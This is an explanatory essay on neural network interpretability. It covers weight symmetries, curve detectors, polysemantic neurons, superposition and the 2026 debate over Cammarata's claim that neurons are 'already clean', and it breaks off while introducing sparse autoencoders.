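Even if every neuron had a correct name, the weights would still take a lot of work to interpret. Each neuron in VGG16's last convolutional layer takes a 3 by 3 patch from each of 512 earlier neurons, so it has 4,608 incoming weights. Interpreting only the largest few isn't enough, because many small weights can together have a greater effect. For example, one input of 1 with a weight of 2 adds 2 to the total, while a thousand inputs of 0.5 with weights of 0.01 add 5.

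The ReLU step also makes the effect of one weight depend on the other inputs. The invented fur-and-curve neuron from earlier has weights of 2 for fur and 1.5 for the curve, and a constant of −2. When the curve input is 0.8, raising the fur input from 0.9 to 1.0 raises the activation by 0.2. When there is no curve, the same change moves the total from −0.2 to 0, and the activation stays at zero. So we can't say how much fur contributes to the activation without knowing the curve input.

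If we knew which neurons were active for a picture, we could treat the network as a weighted sum of the pixels and calculate how much each one contributes to the score. But the set of active neurons changes from picture to picture. Just 50 ReLU neurons can be active or inactive in 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a million billion, although many may never occur.

### Too many weights to inspect

Reading InceptionV1's roughly 6.8 million weights at one second each, day and night, would take 79 days. VGG16's 138 million would take more than four years. Kimi K2, a language model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released for anyone to download in 2025, has about a trillion, which would take around 32,000 years.

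A computer can go through a trillion numbers quickly, but someone still has to tell it what to look for. Olah points out that a compiled operating system is also very large, and that people can often understand such programs eventually. He expects a network to be at least as hard to understand, with no standard procedure and no short answer at the end. The comparison may be optimistic, because people usually write an operating system in parts that can be understood separately, and ordinary training does not push a network to form such parts.

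### Different weights, same scores

Many different sets of weights give exactly the same scores, so a network's behaviour doesn't determine its weights. We therefore can't read each weight as a definite fact about how the network sorts pictures.

One reason is that swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with all their weights, doesn't change the network's output. A layer of n neurons can therefore be in any of n! orders, where n! is n × (n − 1) × … × 1. Three neurons have 6 possible orders. For 512 neurons, the number of orders has 1,167 digits.

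Another reason is that we can change the sizes of the weights without changing the network's output. We can multiply a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and its constant by any positive number c, as long as we divide its outgoing weights by c, because ReLU(cz) = c · ReLU(z). For example, if the fur-and-curve neuron has an outgoing weight of 0.2, we can double its incoming weights and constant and reduce that outgoing weight to 0.1.

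| | Fur weight | Curve weight | Constant | Activation (fur 0.9, curve 0.8) | Outgoing weight | Contribution to the next neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 1.5 | −2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| c = 10 | 20 | 15 | −20 | 10 | 0.02 | 0.2 |

A fur weight of 20 doesn't show that fur matters more than it would with a weight of 2. A negative c wouldn't work, because it would make the neuron active on the pictures where it should be inactive.

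Deng, Shen and Xiong work out both kinds of change for fully connected, convolutional and residual networks in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026). In a network with S weights and constants and H neurons that can be rescaled, at most S − H independent numbers affect what the network computes. For example, a network with three inputs, four hidden neurons and one output has 16 weights and 5 constants, but only 17 of these 21 numbers are independent. Its hidden neurons can also be arranged in 24 equivalent orders. Deng and colleagues prove that, within a broad mathematical class, no other change leaves the scores the same for every possible setting of the weights.

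Particular settings of the weights can allow more changes that leave the network's output the same. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) describes four mechanisms that produce this extra freedom. For instance, if a neuron is inactive on every possible input, we can set its outgoing weights to anything. The paper also proves that some networks have no such freedom. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) uses two further tricks that change the number of neurons. One is to copy a neuron and halve the outgoing weights of both copies. The other is to add a neuron with any incoming weights and set its outgoing weights to zero, like the unused tail detector in an earlier example.

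These symmetries are a smaller obstacle than the missing names, because researchers know exactly what reordering and rescaling do and can allow for them. Weight decay also tends to fix the scale by pushing the incoming and outgoing weights towards a similar total size. In the example, the squared incoming weights add up to 6.25 and the squared outgoing weight is 0.04. Setting c to about 0.28 makes both 0.5, which cuts the sum of squares from 6.29 to 1 without changing the scores.

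The symmetries matter more when we compare networks, because weight number 5,000 in one network has no special connection to weight number 5,000 in another. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022), Godfrey, Brown and colleagues tested whether reordering and rescaling account for all the differences between separately trained networks. They connected the early layers of one small convolutional network to the later layers of another. Accuracy fell by less than about 10 percentage points at all but one layer when they could only reorder and rescale the neurons at the join, and it hardly fell when they could use any weighted mixture of neurons. So even a perfect list of neuron names for one network would not fully carry over to another.

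### Why single neurons are worth looking at

If we could also replace neurons with arbitrary mixtures of each other, we would have no reason to expect a single neuron to mean anything. Rotation is a simple way to mix them. Rotating two neurons with totals a and b by 45 degrees gives new totals of (a + b)/√2 and (b − a)/√2.

Suppose one picture gives the totals (1, −1) and another gives (−1, −1). The ReLU turns these into (1, 0) and (0, 0), so the next layer can respond differently to the two pictures. If we rotate the totals first, they become (0, −1.41) and (−1.41, 0), and the ReLU turns both into (0, 0). The next layer then receives the same input for both pictures, so no choice of later weights can separate them.

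The rotation described in the previous section, which Bau and colleagues applied to AlexNet, came after the ReLU, so the next layer could reverse it. The next layer generally cannot reverse a rotation applied before the ReLU. Godfrey and colleagues prove that it can reverse an invertible mixture applied there only if the mixture only reorders the units and multiplies each by a positive number.

They also tested this on a five-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. They changed the totals in one layer, either by randomly reordering and rescaling them or by applying a random rotation. They then froze everything up to that point and trained the later layers for another 50 passes through the data. The network lost much less accuracy after the reordering and rescaling than after the rotation. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) reports a similar experiment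 in which retraining could not undo a rotation, and the rotated layers did about as badly as layers with untrained random weights.

This makes single neurons special directions for the network's calculations, but it doesn't show that they match human concepts. Godfrey and colleagues looked for a connection by repeating Bau's test on ResNet-50. In the ordinary version, fewer neurons matched concepts after a rotation. When they trained a version without the ReLU at the end of each block of layers, rotating the outputs of those blocks made no difference. This is expected if the ReLU encourages concepts to line up with neurons. But the version without those ReLUs had far fewer matches to begin with, so the rotation had fewer to remove.

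Researchers say a layer's neurons form a privileged basis when something in the design, such as a ReLU, sets single neurons apart from mixtures of them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) gives word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a language model, as an example without one. We can mix those numbers in any reversible way without changing what the network computes, as long as we undo the mixing in the next weights. Even in a privileged basis, according to the paper, features often don't line up with neurons. So failing to find a single neuron for tails doesn't show that the network has no tail feature.

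### Reading a curve detector

According to Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, the conventional wisdom for decades was that networks were inscrutable "black boxes". The best counterexample among image classifiers is a group of ten neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues report in *Zoom In* that all ten respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, and each responds most strongly to a different orientation.

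The curve detectors' main inputs are simpler curve and line detectors in earlier layers. The connection from an earlier curve detector to a later one is a 5 by 5 grid of weights, one for each position. When both neurons respond most strongly to the same orientation, the large positive weights form the shape of the curve, with small negative weights or zeros around them. The later neuron is therefore active when short curved pieces line up along a longer curve. When the earlier neuron responds most strongly to the opposite orientation, the weights along the curve are negative.

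Olah and colleagues checked this interpretation in seven ways:

- They generated pictures that strongly activated the neurons, and the pictures showed curves.
- The photographs that activated the neurons most also showed curves, while those with moderate activations mostly showed imperfect or slightly misaligned ones.
- The neurons responded as expected to artificial curves, and only weakly to straight lines and sharp corners.
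- When the researchers rotated a photograph, one neuron's activation faded and that of the neuron for the next orientation rose.
- The incoming weights formed a method for detecting curves.
- Later neurons used the curve detectors to detect circles, spirals and other curved shapes.
- A network with weights set by hand produced similar curve detectors.

The last check is the most demanding because it requires someone to know what the weights should be. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) compared the handmade neurons with the originals on artificial curves and found that the two behaved similarly across a range of sizes and orientations. Rohin Shah writes in the Alignment Newsletter that one of the researchers set around 50,000 weights without looking at the original network.

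However, the handmade version handled different colours and textures less well than the original. Olah and colleagues had identified the main method, but they say the original neurons also have many smaller weights whose role they don't understand.

Curves were also an easy case to study. They are easy to draw, the neurons that detect them are close to the pixels, and the ten neurons are roughly rotated copies of each other, as are many of the neurons that feed them. Shah writes that this symmetry reduces what people need to understand by a factor of about 50. A tail detector would be deeper in the network, and we couldn't draw thousands of realistic tails by varying an angle and a radius.

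### Dogs facing left and right

The same researchers traced a circuit (a set of neurons and the weights between them) that spans four layers and detects dogs' heads. It has one pathway for heads facing left and another for heads facing right. Each pathway has negative weights to the other, and later neurons add the two results together.

This helps the network distinguish a head from a jumble of its parts. Suppose the evidence for a left-facing head is 0.9 and the evidence for a right-facing one is 0.2. If each pathway subtracts the other's evidence, the left neuron puts out 0.7 and the right neuron puts out 0, because its total is negative. A later neuron that adds the two outputs puts out 0.7, and would do the same if the dog faced right and the values were swapped. But if a jumble of eyes, fur and snouts gives 0.9 for both directions, both neurons put out 0 and the later neuron stays inactive.

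Olah and colleagues were surprised that training had produced this arrangement, because a network could look for the same parts in any order. The weights also matched the geometry in other ways. For example, neurons that respond to a head and neck together detect the head only on the correct side of the neck.

Researchers tested the circuit by removing the neuron that detects right-facing heads and necks. According to Olah's slides, the network then misclassified animals that faced right. This is good evidence that the network uses the neuron, although the slides don't give an error rate. Olah and colleagues also mention that some parts of the head influence later neurons by more direct routes, so the two pathways are only part of the mechanism.

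### How much of the network did they understand?

According to the slides, the team estimated that by 2020 it understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well", including about 80% of those in the early layers. It must therefore have understood less than 30% of those in the later layers, where a tail detector would probably be. Understanding what a neuron responds to also takes much less work than understanding all its weights.

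The work was slow even on a network this small. The researchers expected to spend a week on the ten curve detectors, but studied them for months. At a rate of one month for every ten neurons, studying all of InceptionV1 would take 83 years. Getting a rough idea of what a neuron does takes far less time, and once researchers have studied one group closely, they can reuse their tools on others. Still, Olah wrote in his slides that nobody at the time fully understood any non-trivial network, and he proposed InceptionV1 as the obvious one to try first.

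### Are networks grown rather than built?

People often explain this by saying that neural networks are grown rather than built. This is a fair description of where the weights come from, because developers choose the conditions, such as the training pictures and the number of layers, and the detectors form without anyone designing them. The comparison also suggests a sensible way to study networks, which Olah and colleagues liken to early biology with a microscope, when people described cells before they had a theory of them.

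But networks are easier to study than the comparison may suggest. Researchers can record every neuron in a network, switch one off, and run the same picture again with everything else unchanged, which biologists can't do with the cells of a squirrel.

Comparing training to growth can also mislead, because squirrels inherit a plan that gives them all the same organs in the same places, while a network's random starting weights help decide which detectors form and where. Olah and colleagues suspect that similar features form in many networks, and they found curve detectors in several network designs. They describe their evidence as anecdotal. If they are wrong, researchers may have to study each important network almost from scratch.

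Calling a network "grown" can also make it easy to overlook how much people decide. In the example with squirrels on grass and rabbits on bare floors, the network learned to rely on grass because of the photographs someone chose. The developers could have fixed this by using different photographs, even without being able to read the weights.

A network's weights come from training rather than human design, but this only partly explains why they are hard to read. Compiled programs are also hard to read once the names are removed, even though people wrote them. And researchers worked out the main method of curve detectors, which developed during training, well enough to build a copy.

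## Why does one neuron respond to both cat faces and car fronts?

*Zoom In*, the essay in which Olah and colleagues described the curve detectors, also described a neuron in a later layer of InceptionV1 that seemed to have no single meaning. It "responds to cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs", as quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*. Olah and colleagues considered whether these things had something in common, but rejected the idea because pictures generated for the neuron seemed to show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts.

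A polysemantic neuron like this makes the weights around it hard to interpret. Suppose it outputs 1 for a cat's face and 1 for the front of a car, and has a weight of 0.5 to the "tabby cat" score. Every car front then raises the tabby score by 0.5, and another neuron, perhaps one that detects wheels, has to cancel the increase with a weight of −0.5. Someone who read that second weight alone might think the network had learned something about cats and wheels, when the weight only corrects for the first neuron's response to cars.

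Cat faces and car fronts rarely appear in the same photograph, so sharing a neuron between them does little harm. This suggested that a layer with more useful features than neurons could keep them all by storing several in the same neurons. *Zoom In* gave a second piece of evidence for this. One neuron cleanly detected cars, but its connections to the next layer were spread over neurons that mainly detected dogs. Olah and colleagues thought the network was storing the car feature among the dog neurons, and they called this superposition.

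### More features than neurons

A layer with n neurons has room for only n directions that are all perpendicular, but for many more that are nearly perpendicular. The overlap between two directions of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for identical ones. The layer containing the cat-and-car neuron has 832 neurons, and two random directions in that space typically overlap by only about 1/√832, or 0.035. For any fixed limit on the overlap, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

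The word "superposition" also has an older and broader meaning. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) credits Paul Smolensky with a formal definition in 1990, and illustrates the idea with an elephant and a pink ball. If we add a network's activations for a picture of the elephant to its activations for a picture of the ball, the sum is close to its activations for a picture of both. Unlike the newer hypothesis, this older meaning doesn't require more features than neurons.

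*Toy Models of Superposition*, by Elhage and others at Anthropic and Harvard, studies the newer hypothesis in a network small enough to understand completely. Its input x is a list of n made-up features. Each is zero with a fixed probability, called the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then reconstruct it:

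x' = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of the table W is one feature's direction in the m-dimensional middle layer. Multiplying x by W adds up the directions of the features present. Multiplying the result by Wᵀ measures how far that sum points along each feature's direction. The program then adds a constant (from b) to each value and applies the ReLU. Training reduces the squared difference between x' and x, with more weight on features the researchers marked as important.

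If we write wᵢ for the direction of feature i, its reconstructed value is

x'ᵢ = ReLU((wᵢ·wᵢ)xᵢ + Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ)

where the sum runs over all the other features. This sum is called interference. It is zero if the directions are perpendicular or if no other feature is present.

### Five features in two dimensions

Suppose m is 2 and the five features are a tail, a wheel, a window, a flower and a ladder. We can space their directions evenly around a circle, 72° apart. Neighbouring directions then overlap by cos 72° = 0.31, and directions two places apart overlap by cos 144° = −0.81.

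If only the tail is present, with a value of 1, WᵀWx is 1 for the tail, 0.31 for its neighbours (wheel and ladder) and −0.81 for the other two features. Adding a constant of −0.31 lowers the tail to 0.69 and its neighbours to 0, and the ReLU then sets the negative values to 0. If we make every direction about 1.2 times as long and change the constant to −0.45, the tail comes out at 1 and everything else at 0. The same settings work for each of the other features, so two numbers are enough to store any one of the five.

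The trouble starts when two features are present together.

| Present in the input | Tail | Wheel | Window | Flower | Ladder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tail | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tail and wheel | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tail and window | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When a tail and a window appear together, the network outputs only a faint wheel, because the wheel's direction lies between theirs. Whether superposition is worthwhile therefore depends on how often features appear together like this. The next table compares the arrangement above with a network that stores two features perfectly and always outputs the average value for the other three. For simplicity, each feature is either 0 or 1 and occurs independently of the others.

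| Chance that each feature is present | Average squared error, two features stored | Average squared error, five features stored |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.030 | 0.0013 |
| 10% | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 1.5 |

With rare features, storing all five reduces the error by a factor of more than 20. With common ones it doubles the error.

Trained networks behave in a similar way. *Toy Models of Superposition* reports that with five features of decreasing importance and two dimensions, a network trained on inputs with no zeros stored the two most important features and dropped the rest. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the network stored four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. The ReLU makes this possible by removing small amounts of interference.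 Without it, the network keeps only the most important features, much as the linear networks that Saxe and his colleagues studied keep only the strongest modes.

We can treat the two dimensions as two neurons. If the tail's direction lies along the first neuron, that neuron's activation is positive for tails, wheels and ladders, and negative for windows and flowers. The pictures that activate it most would show three unrelated things. When Elhage and her co-authors added a ReLU to the middle layer as well, neurons tended to respond to one feature when features were common and to several when features were rare.

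This explains how polysemantic neurons could help a network represent more features than it has neurons. However, the researchers chose the toy network's features in advance and trained it only to reproduce them. The experiment shows that training can produce superposition, but not how often it does so in a network that classifies photographs.

### Mixed neurons without superposition

Superposition is one possible cause of the polysemanticity we observe in neurons. If a layer stores more features than it has neurons, some of its neurons must be polysemantic. But we can't infer superposition from a polysemantic neuron, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains.

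Suppose a layer has two neurons and only two features, with the tail's direction at (0.71, 0.71) and the wheel's at (0.71, −0.71). The first neuron is polysemantic because it responds equally to tails and wheels. But the two directions are perpendicular, so the features don't interfere with each other, and we could separate them perfectly by rotating the layer 45 degrees. A network might also store two things in different ranges of one neuron's activation, with values around 0.5 for one and around 1 for the other.

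Features can also end up in the same neuron by accident. The starting weights help determine which neuron becomes the tail detector and which becomes the wheel detector, and sometimes the same neuron becomes both. If 100 features are each assigned to one of 1,000 neurons at random, each of the 4,950 pairs of features has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing a neuron. We would expect about five pairs to do so, even though about 900 neurons are unused. *Features*, an online textbook chapter, calls this incidental polysemanticity and says it can arise without any shortage of neurons. Such a mixture would not help the network, and different starting weights would give different pairs.

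All these explanations accept that cat faces and car fronts have nothing to do with each other.

### A V shape

Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, rejected that assumption in October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers, himself included, misread the best-known examples of polysemanticity and superposition. He now works at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, and he calls the essay informal and a working hypothesis.

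According to excerpts on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, Cammarata looked again at the pictures that activate the cat-and-car neuron, spent a few seconds considering what they might have in common, and decided it was a V shape. A cat's face narrows from the ears to the chin, and the front of a car comes to a similar point when seen at an angle.

Other pictures support this. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and the faces of foxes, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The flames and pool tables matter most, because anyone can find something that cats and cars have in common, and a name invented to fit those two is only convincing if it also fits other examples. Cat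 legs, the third item in the 2020 description, are a less obvious fit, though two legs standing apart form a V.

The V shape may not fully explain the neuron's response. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V as their common feature. A plain V drawn on a white background would be a good test, since artificial curves were part of the evidence for the curve detectors. If the V barely activated the neuron, "pointed fronts of cats, cars and some other things" would be a better name for what it detects.

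A similar explanation could apply to the AlexNet neuron in the parts study that responded to wheels on cars, legs on cows and paws on cats. Annotators named three different parts, but all three are what the object stands on. Cammarata found more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that he believes detect a pose shared by dogs, cars and other objects. He suggests trying to describe such neurons without using any groups of nouns. This is similar to Zhang and colleagues' point about cutlery, that a neuron can look like a mixture because people lack a word for what it detects.

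Cammarata also reinterprets the car detector whose connections spread over dog neurons. If the network were storing the car in those dog neurons, later neurons would have to recover it by combining them in the right proportions. Cammarata says no later neuron does this. To his knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit of this kind in the six years since.

### Repairing the last layer

One neuron doesn't show how common polysemanticity is. InceptionV1's last layers contained many neurons that nobody could interpret, which Cammarata attributes to the network's design. He trained new versions of the same size on the same pictures, adding design improvements from later networks that help deep layers learn. He had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original network's last layer, but with these changes he judges 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

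Under superposition, a smaller network should mix more unrelated things in each neuron, since it has fewer neurons for the same features. Cammarata trained versions of a network across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that this extra mixing didn't happen. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories, such as all kinds of car, which larger versions divided between many neurons. A small network might have one neuron for any furry tail, for example, where a large one has separate neurons for the tails of foxes, squirrels and long-haired cats.

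This is stronger evidence than the V shape, because it compares networks that differ in one respect at a time. It still depends on people judging which neurons are easy to interpret, and even if a well-designed network has no superposition, the original may still have had some. Cammarata therefore also retrained the original design, which again produced untidy late layers, and followed the least legible neurons he could find during training. He reports that they grew to detect patterns next to the ones they already detected.

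### Recursive generalisation

Cammarata calls this kind of growth recursive generalisation, and compares it to a branch that puts out smaller branches. His clearest example is a neuron in a language model that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained network might list "iy" and "do it yourself" as two unrelated meanings, because they are linked through "diy" rather than directly.

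The way ReLU networks train gives some reason to expect this. A neuron that is inactive on a picture gets no correction from it, so it can't start responding to something that doesn't activate it at all. A neuron that is slightly active does get a correction, and if more activity would help, its response grows. Suppose a tail detector outputs 0.1 on a fox's face because of the fur at the face's edge, and the "fox" score needs to rise. The corrections could strengthen the weights from fur and then from pointed ears, until the neuron responded to some fox faces with no tail in view. A series of small, useful changes like these might leave the neuron responding to a combination of things that looks arbitrary.

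In superposition, things share a neuron because they rarely occur together, whether or not they are alike, while in recursive generalisation they share one because they are alike, at least from one step to the next. If Cammarata is right, researchers can learn something about the network from how things are grouped, and can study its neurons without first separating the features mixed in each one. Mixtures that arise by chance from the starting weights would be a problem for his account too, since they don't depend on any likeness.

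### From 1.7% to 90%

The essay's most quoted figures are about language models. In these, "neuron" usually means a unit in an MLP, the part of each layer that most resembles an ordinary layer of an image network. (The other main part, attention, moves information between words.)

In 2023, Cammarata started a project at OpenAI that used one language model to explain the neurons of another, GPT-2 XL. The explaining model read passages in which a neuron was active and wrote a short description of it. A model then predicted the neuron's activation on each word from the description alone, and the researchers scored the description by the accuracy of those predictions. By the most generous measure, about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons passed, or around 5,200. In the same year, researchers at Anthropic rated the interpretability of neurons in a small one-layer model from 0 to 14, and the median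 neuron got 0.

Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata has gone back to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and looked at a random sample of 500 neurons. He estimates that about 70% have just one main meaning. His essay also gives preliminary estimates for "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, a newer and larger model that anyone can download. He estimates that roughly 90% have one main job, often with a few related minor ones. About 7% have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

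A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. A ReLU neuron has only a positive pole, but a neuron in Qwen3-32B can have both. It computes two totals from its inputs, called the gate and the up value, and its activation is SiLU(gate) × up, where SiLU is a smoothed version of the ReLU. If the gate is 3, SiLU(gate) is about 2.86, so an up value of 2 gives an activation of about 5.7, and an up value of −2 gives about −5.7. The same neuron could therefore detect French verbs with its positive pole and baseball with its negative pole. Someone auditing neurons might count this as one neuron with two unrelated jobs, whereas someone auditing poles would count two poles with one job each.

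So the rise from 1.7% to 90% combines several changes. The 90% comes from a different model and counts poles. The 70% comes from the same model as the 1.7%, but the criterion changed. In 2023, a description had to predict how active the neuron would be from word to word, whereas in 2026 the neuron had to have one main meaning.

These standards can give opposite answers for the same neuron. Cammarata mentions one in Qwen3-32B that responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Judged by its strongest responses, it has one main meaning. But if weak responses make up most of its activity, the description "the Titanic" would predict its overall activity badly. Similarly, the names that LINE gave to neurons in a ResNet-50 fit their strongest responses well but explained little of their other activity. As thezvi puts it, the essay does not show an "apples-to-apples"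 jump in how many neurons people can interpret.

Cammarata says much of this himself. The share depends on how weak an activation one includes and on what one counts as a single thing. He gave a number because early readers wanted a reference point, but he thinks the reason things share a neuron matters more.

### Is "one main job" enough?

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He thinks the essay's standard for a single meaning is too loose, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

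An inspector who wanted to know whether a text contained "iy" couldn't rely on the neuron that responds to both "iy" and "do it yourself". Cammarata thinks a neuron with two or three related meanings is one neuron with a few grouped meanings, and that the grouping probably causes the network no trouble. But if meanings linked by any chain of small steps count as one, nearly any mixture would qualify, since most things can be linked through enough intermediates. Cammarata's claim needs a limit on the length of the chain, or a way to predict where a neuron will branch.

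Cammarata's best reply is that mixtures that looked arbitrary have often turned out not to be. In one large language model, he found a neuron that responded mostly to "pr" but also to some scrambled-looking web addresses and some Bengali text. The addresses were in Base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, and contained "pr" words when he decoded them. The Bengali also turned out to involve "pr". He also found that some of the Titanic neuron's apparently unrelated responses came just before the word "boat". The software used to assess the context had missed this connection because it processed only earlier words. These are individual cases, and a researcher who expects to find a connection may search until one turns up.

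Nanda also worries, Hindustan Times reports, that making sense of some of what a neuron does is far from a guarantee of a complete picture. This worry would remain even if every neuron had one clear meaning. A neuron for pointed objects might do something quite different when it is active together with one for socks. Just 1,000 neurons form 499,500 pairs, and most computations involve many more than two neurons. Cammarata responds that understanding builds up as in a crossword, because each neuron that researchers understand limits what its neighbours can mean. He says the hope that this might be most of what people need is highly speculative.

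Others doubt that the essay changes much. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary, relays two reactions from MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts, of Stanford University, considers the essay little more than a hunch and thinks the underlying problems are as hard as before. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of leading models' inner workings. His figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be true if it is much easier to say what most neurons respond to than to explain what they compute together.

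Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the outcome. Investors valued it at $1.25 billion in February 2026, and its business depends on the idea that people can understand AI models. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks about buying or partnering with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Some of the most excited public reactions came from OpenAI employees. This doesn't make the claims false, and Cammarata is arguing against conclusions he helped establish. But people with a stake in the answer judged which neurons were "easy to interpret", so tests that outsiders can repeat deserve more weight.

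### The follow-up paper

A more systematic study from Goodfire, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026), examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides many of its neurons into groups called experts and uses only a few groups for each token (a word or piece of a word).

To test how much the weak activations matter, they first switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts for each token. The model's average prediction error rose by 2.9%. This answers part of the criticism that Cammarata's audit concentrated on strong activations, since the model's predictions seem to depend mostly on those. But the error could have risen much more on rare kinds of text, which have little effect on the average.

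Tigges and colleagues then defined a neuron's meaning by its role in the network instead of by the texts that activate it. For each neuron, they traced which earlier parts of the model made it active and which later parts used its output, and grouped the cases into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode with by far the largest effect, but they say some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

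In a third set of tests, AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions, and the researchers checked whether the descriptions predicted anything:

- A model that read the description could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- The researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones that a model had predicted from the description. This recovered 73% of the damage that it was possible to recover.
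- Agents could write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because random text is an easy comparison. Even a description as vague as "ships" would separate passages about the Titanic from random passages about cookery and tax. Precision would also be low for rarely active neurons, as it was for the tail detector when tails were rare. If a neuron is active in one passage out of 1,000, and the description gives the right answer 95% of the time whether or not the neuron is active, then the neuron is active in only about 2% of the passages the description picks out.

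The replacement test is more demanding because it checks the strength of an activation as well as its presence, and because a wrong prediction affects the model's output. Suppose switching off a neuron raises the error by 1 unit, and the best possible replacement would recover only 0.8 units. The descriptions would then recover 0.73 × 0.8 = 0.58 units. The test is much closer to the 2023 standard than a judgement about main meanings is, although it covers only strong activations.

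### Tests by other groups

Before the essay appeared, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had found that neurons in language models were better units of study than their reputation suggested. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they showed that circuits made of MLP neurons needed as few units as circuits made of features from sparse autoencoders, the second networks that researchers train to separate mixed activations. If a model spread each concept thinly over hundreds of neurons, the neuron circuits should have needed many more units.

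Arora and colleagues, who presented the work at the ICML conference, also built a method for tracing circuits directly through the neurons, using gradients to estimate how much each neuron contributed to an output. The result removes one practical reason for replacing neurons with autoencoder features. It doesn't show that each neuron in a circuit has one meaning, because a small circuit can still consist of polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things.

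In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) came closer to answering this question by looking at what a neuron adds to a model's output instead of what activates it. One neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes the word "John" more likely both in questions about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in questions about John, the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged only by the topics that activate it, the neuron looks like a typical polysemantic neuron. An automatic description of when it is active did not mention John.

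In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They did this work at Anthropic, so it provides some support from outside Goodfire. They also found that facts are usually spread over many neurons, though these neurons mostly represent things related to the fact. Someone who wanted to remove one fact from a model would still have to change many neurons, even if each was easy to name.

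*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a post under the pseudonym inneratom-ai (2026), is less encouraging about size. It points out that the sparsity figures of Tigges and colleagues come from one model, and repeats the measurement on 23 models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. It measures how many neurons each model had to keep active on each token to hold the rise in error to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. Both shares are far above the 7.8% in Goodfire's test, which also left one always-active expert untouched. Larger models may have narrower neurons that are easier to name, as Cammarata claims, but people would have to follow many more of them to explain a single word.

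Superposition may also occur in only some parts of a network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream, the running total that each layer of a language model reads from and adds to. She doesn't expect it in the MLP neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would create too much interference. She also cites a method that splits a model's weights into separate working parts. It found fewer parts in the MLPs than there were neurons, which would mean that the MLPs had no shortage of neurons.

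The residual stream needs much more compression. GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons all add their output to a running total of only 1,600 numbers, so at most 1,600 of their output directions could be perpendicular and the rest have to overlap. Residual image networks such as ResNet-50 also keep a running total, because each group of layers adds its output to its input. A tail neuron inside one of those groups could be easy to name, while the signal it adds to the total overlaps with those from many other neurons.

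## Can mixed activations be separated into readable features?

Under the superposition hypothesis, a layer can store tails and wheels in the same neurons, so we can't identify either one from a single neuron. We might still recover both from the whole layer by working out which features add up to the activations we see. The usual tool for this is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few learned directions. Training it doesn't change the first network's weights.

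### How a sparse autoencoder works

The autoencoder's list usually has many more directions than the layer has neurons. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a simple sparse autoencoder. Its first half, the encoder, calculates how much of each direction is present. For a vector of activations x, the amount of direction i is

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ·(x − b) + cᵢ)

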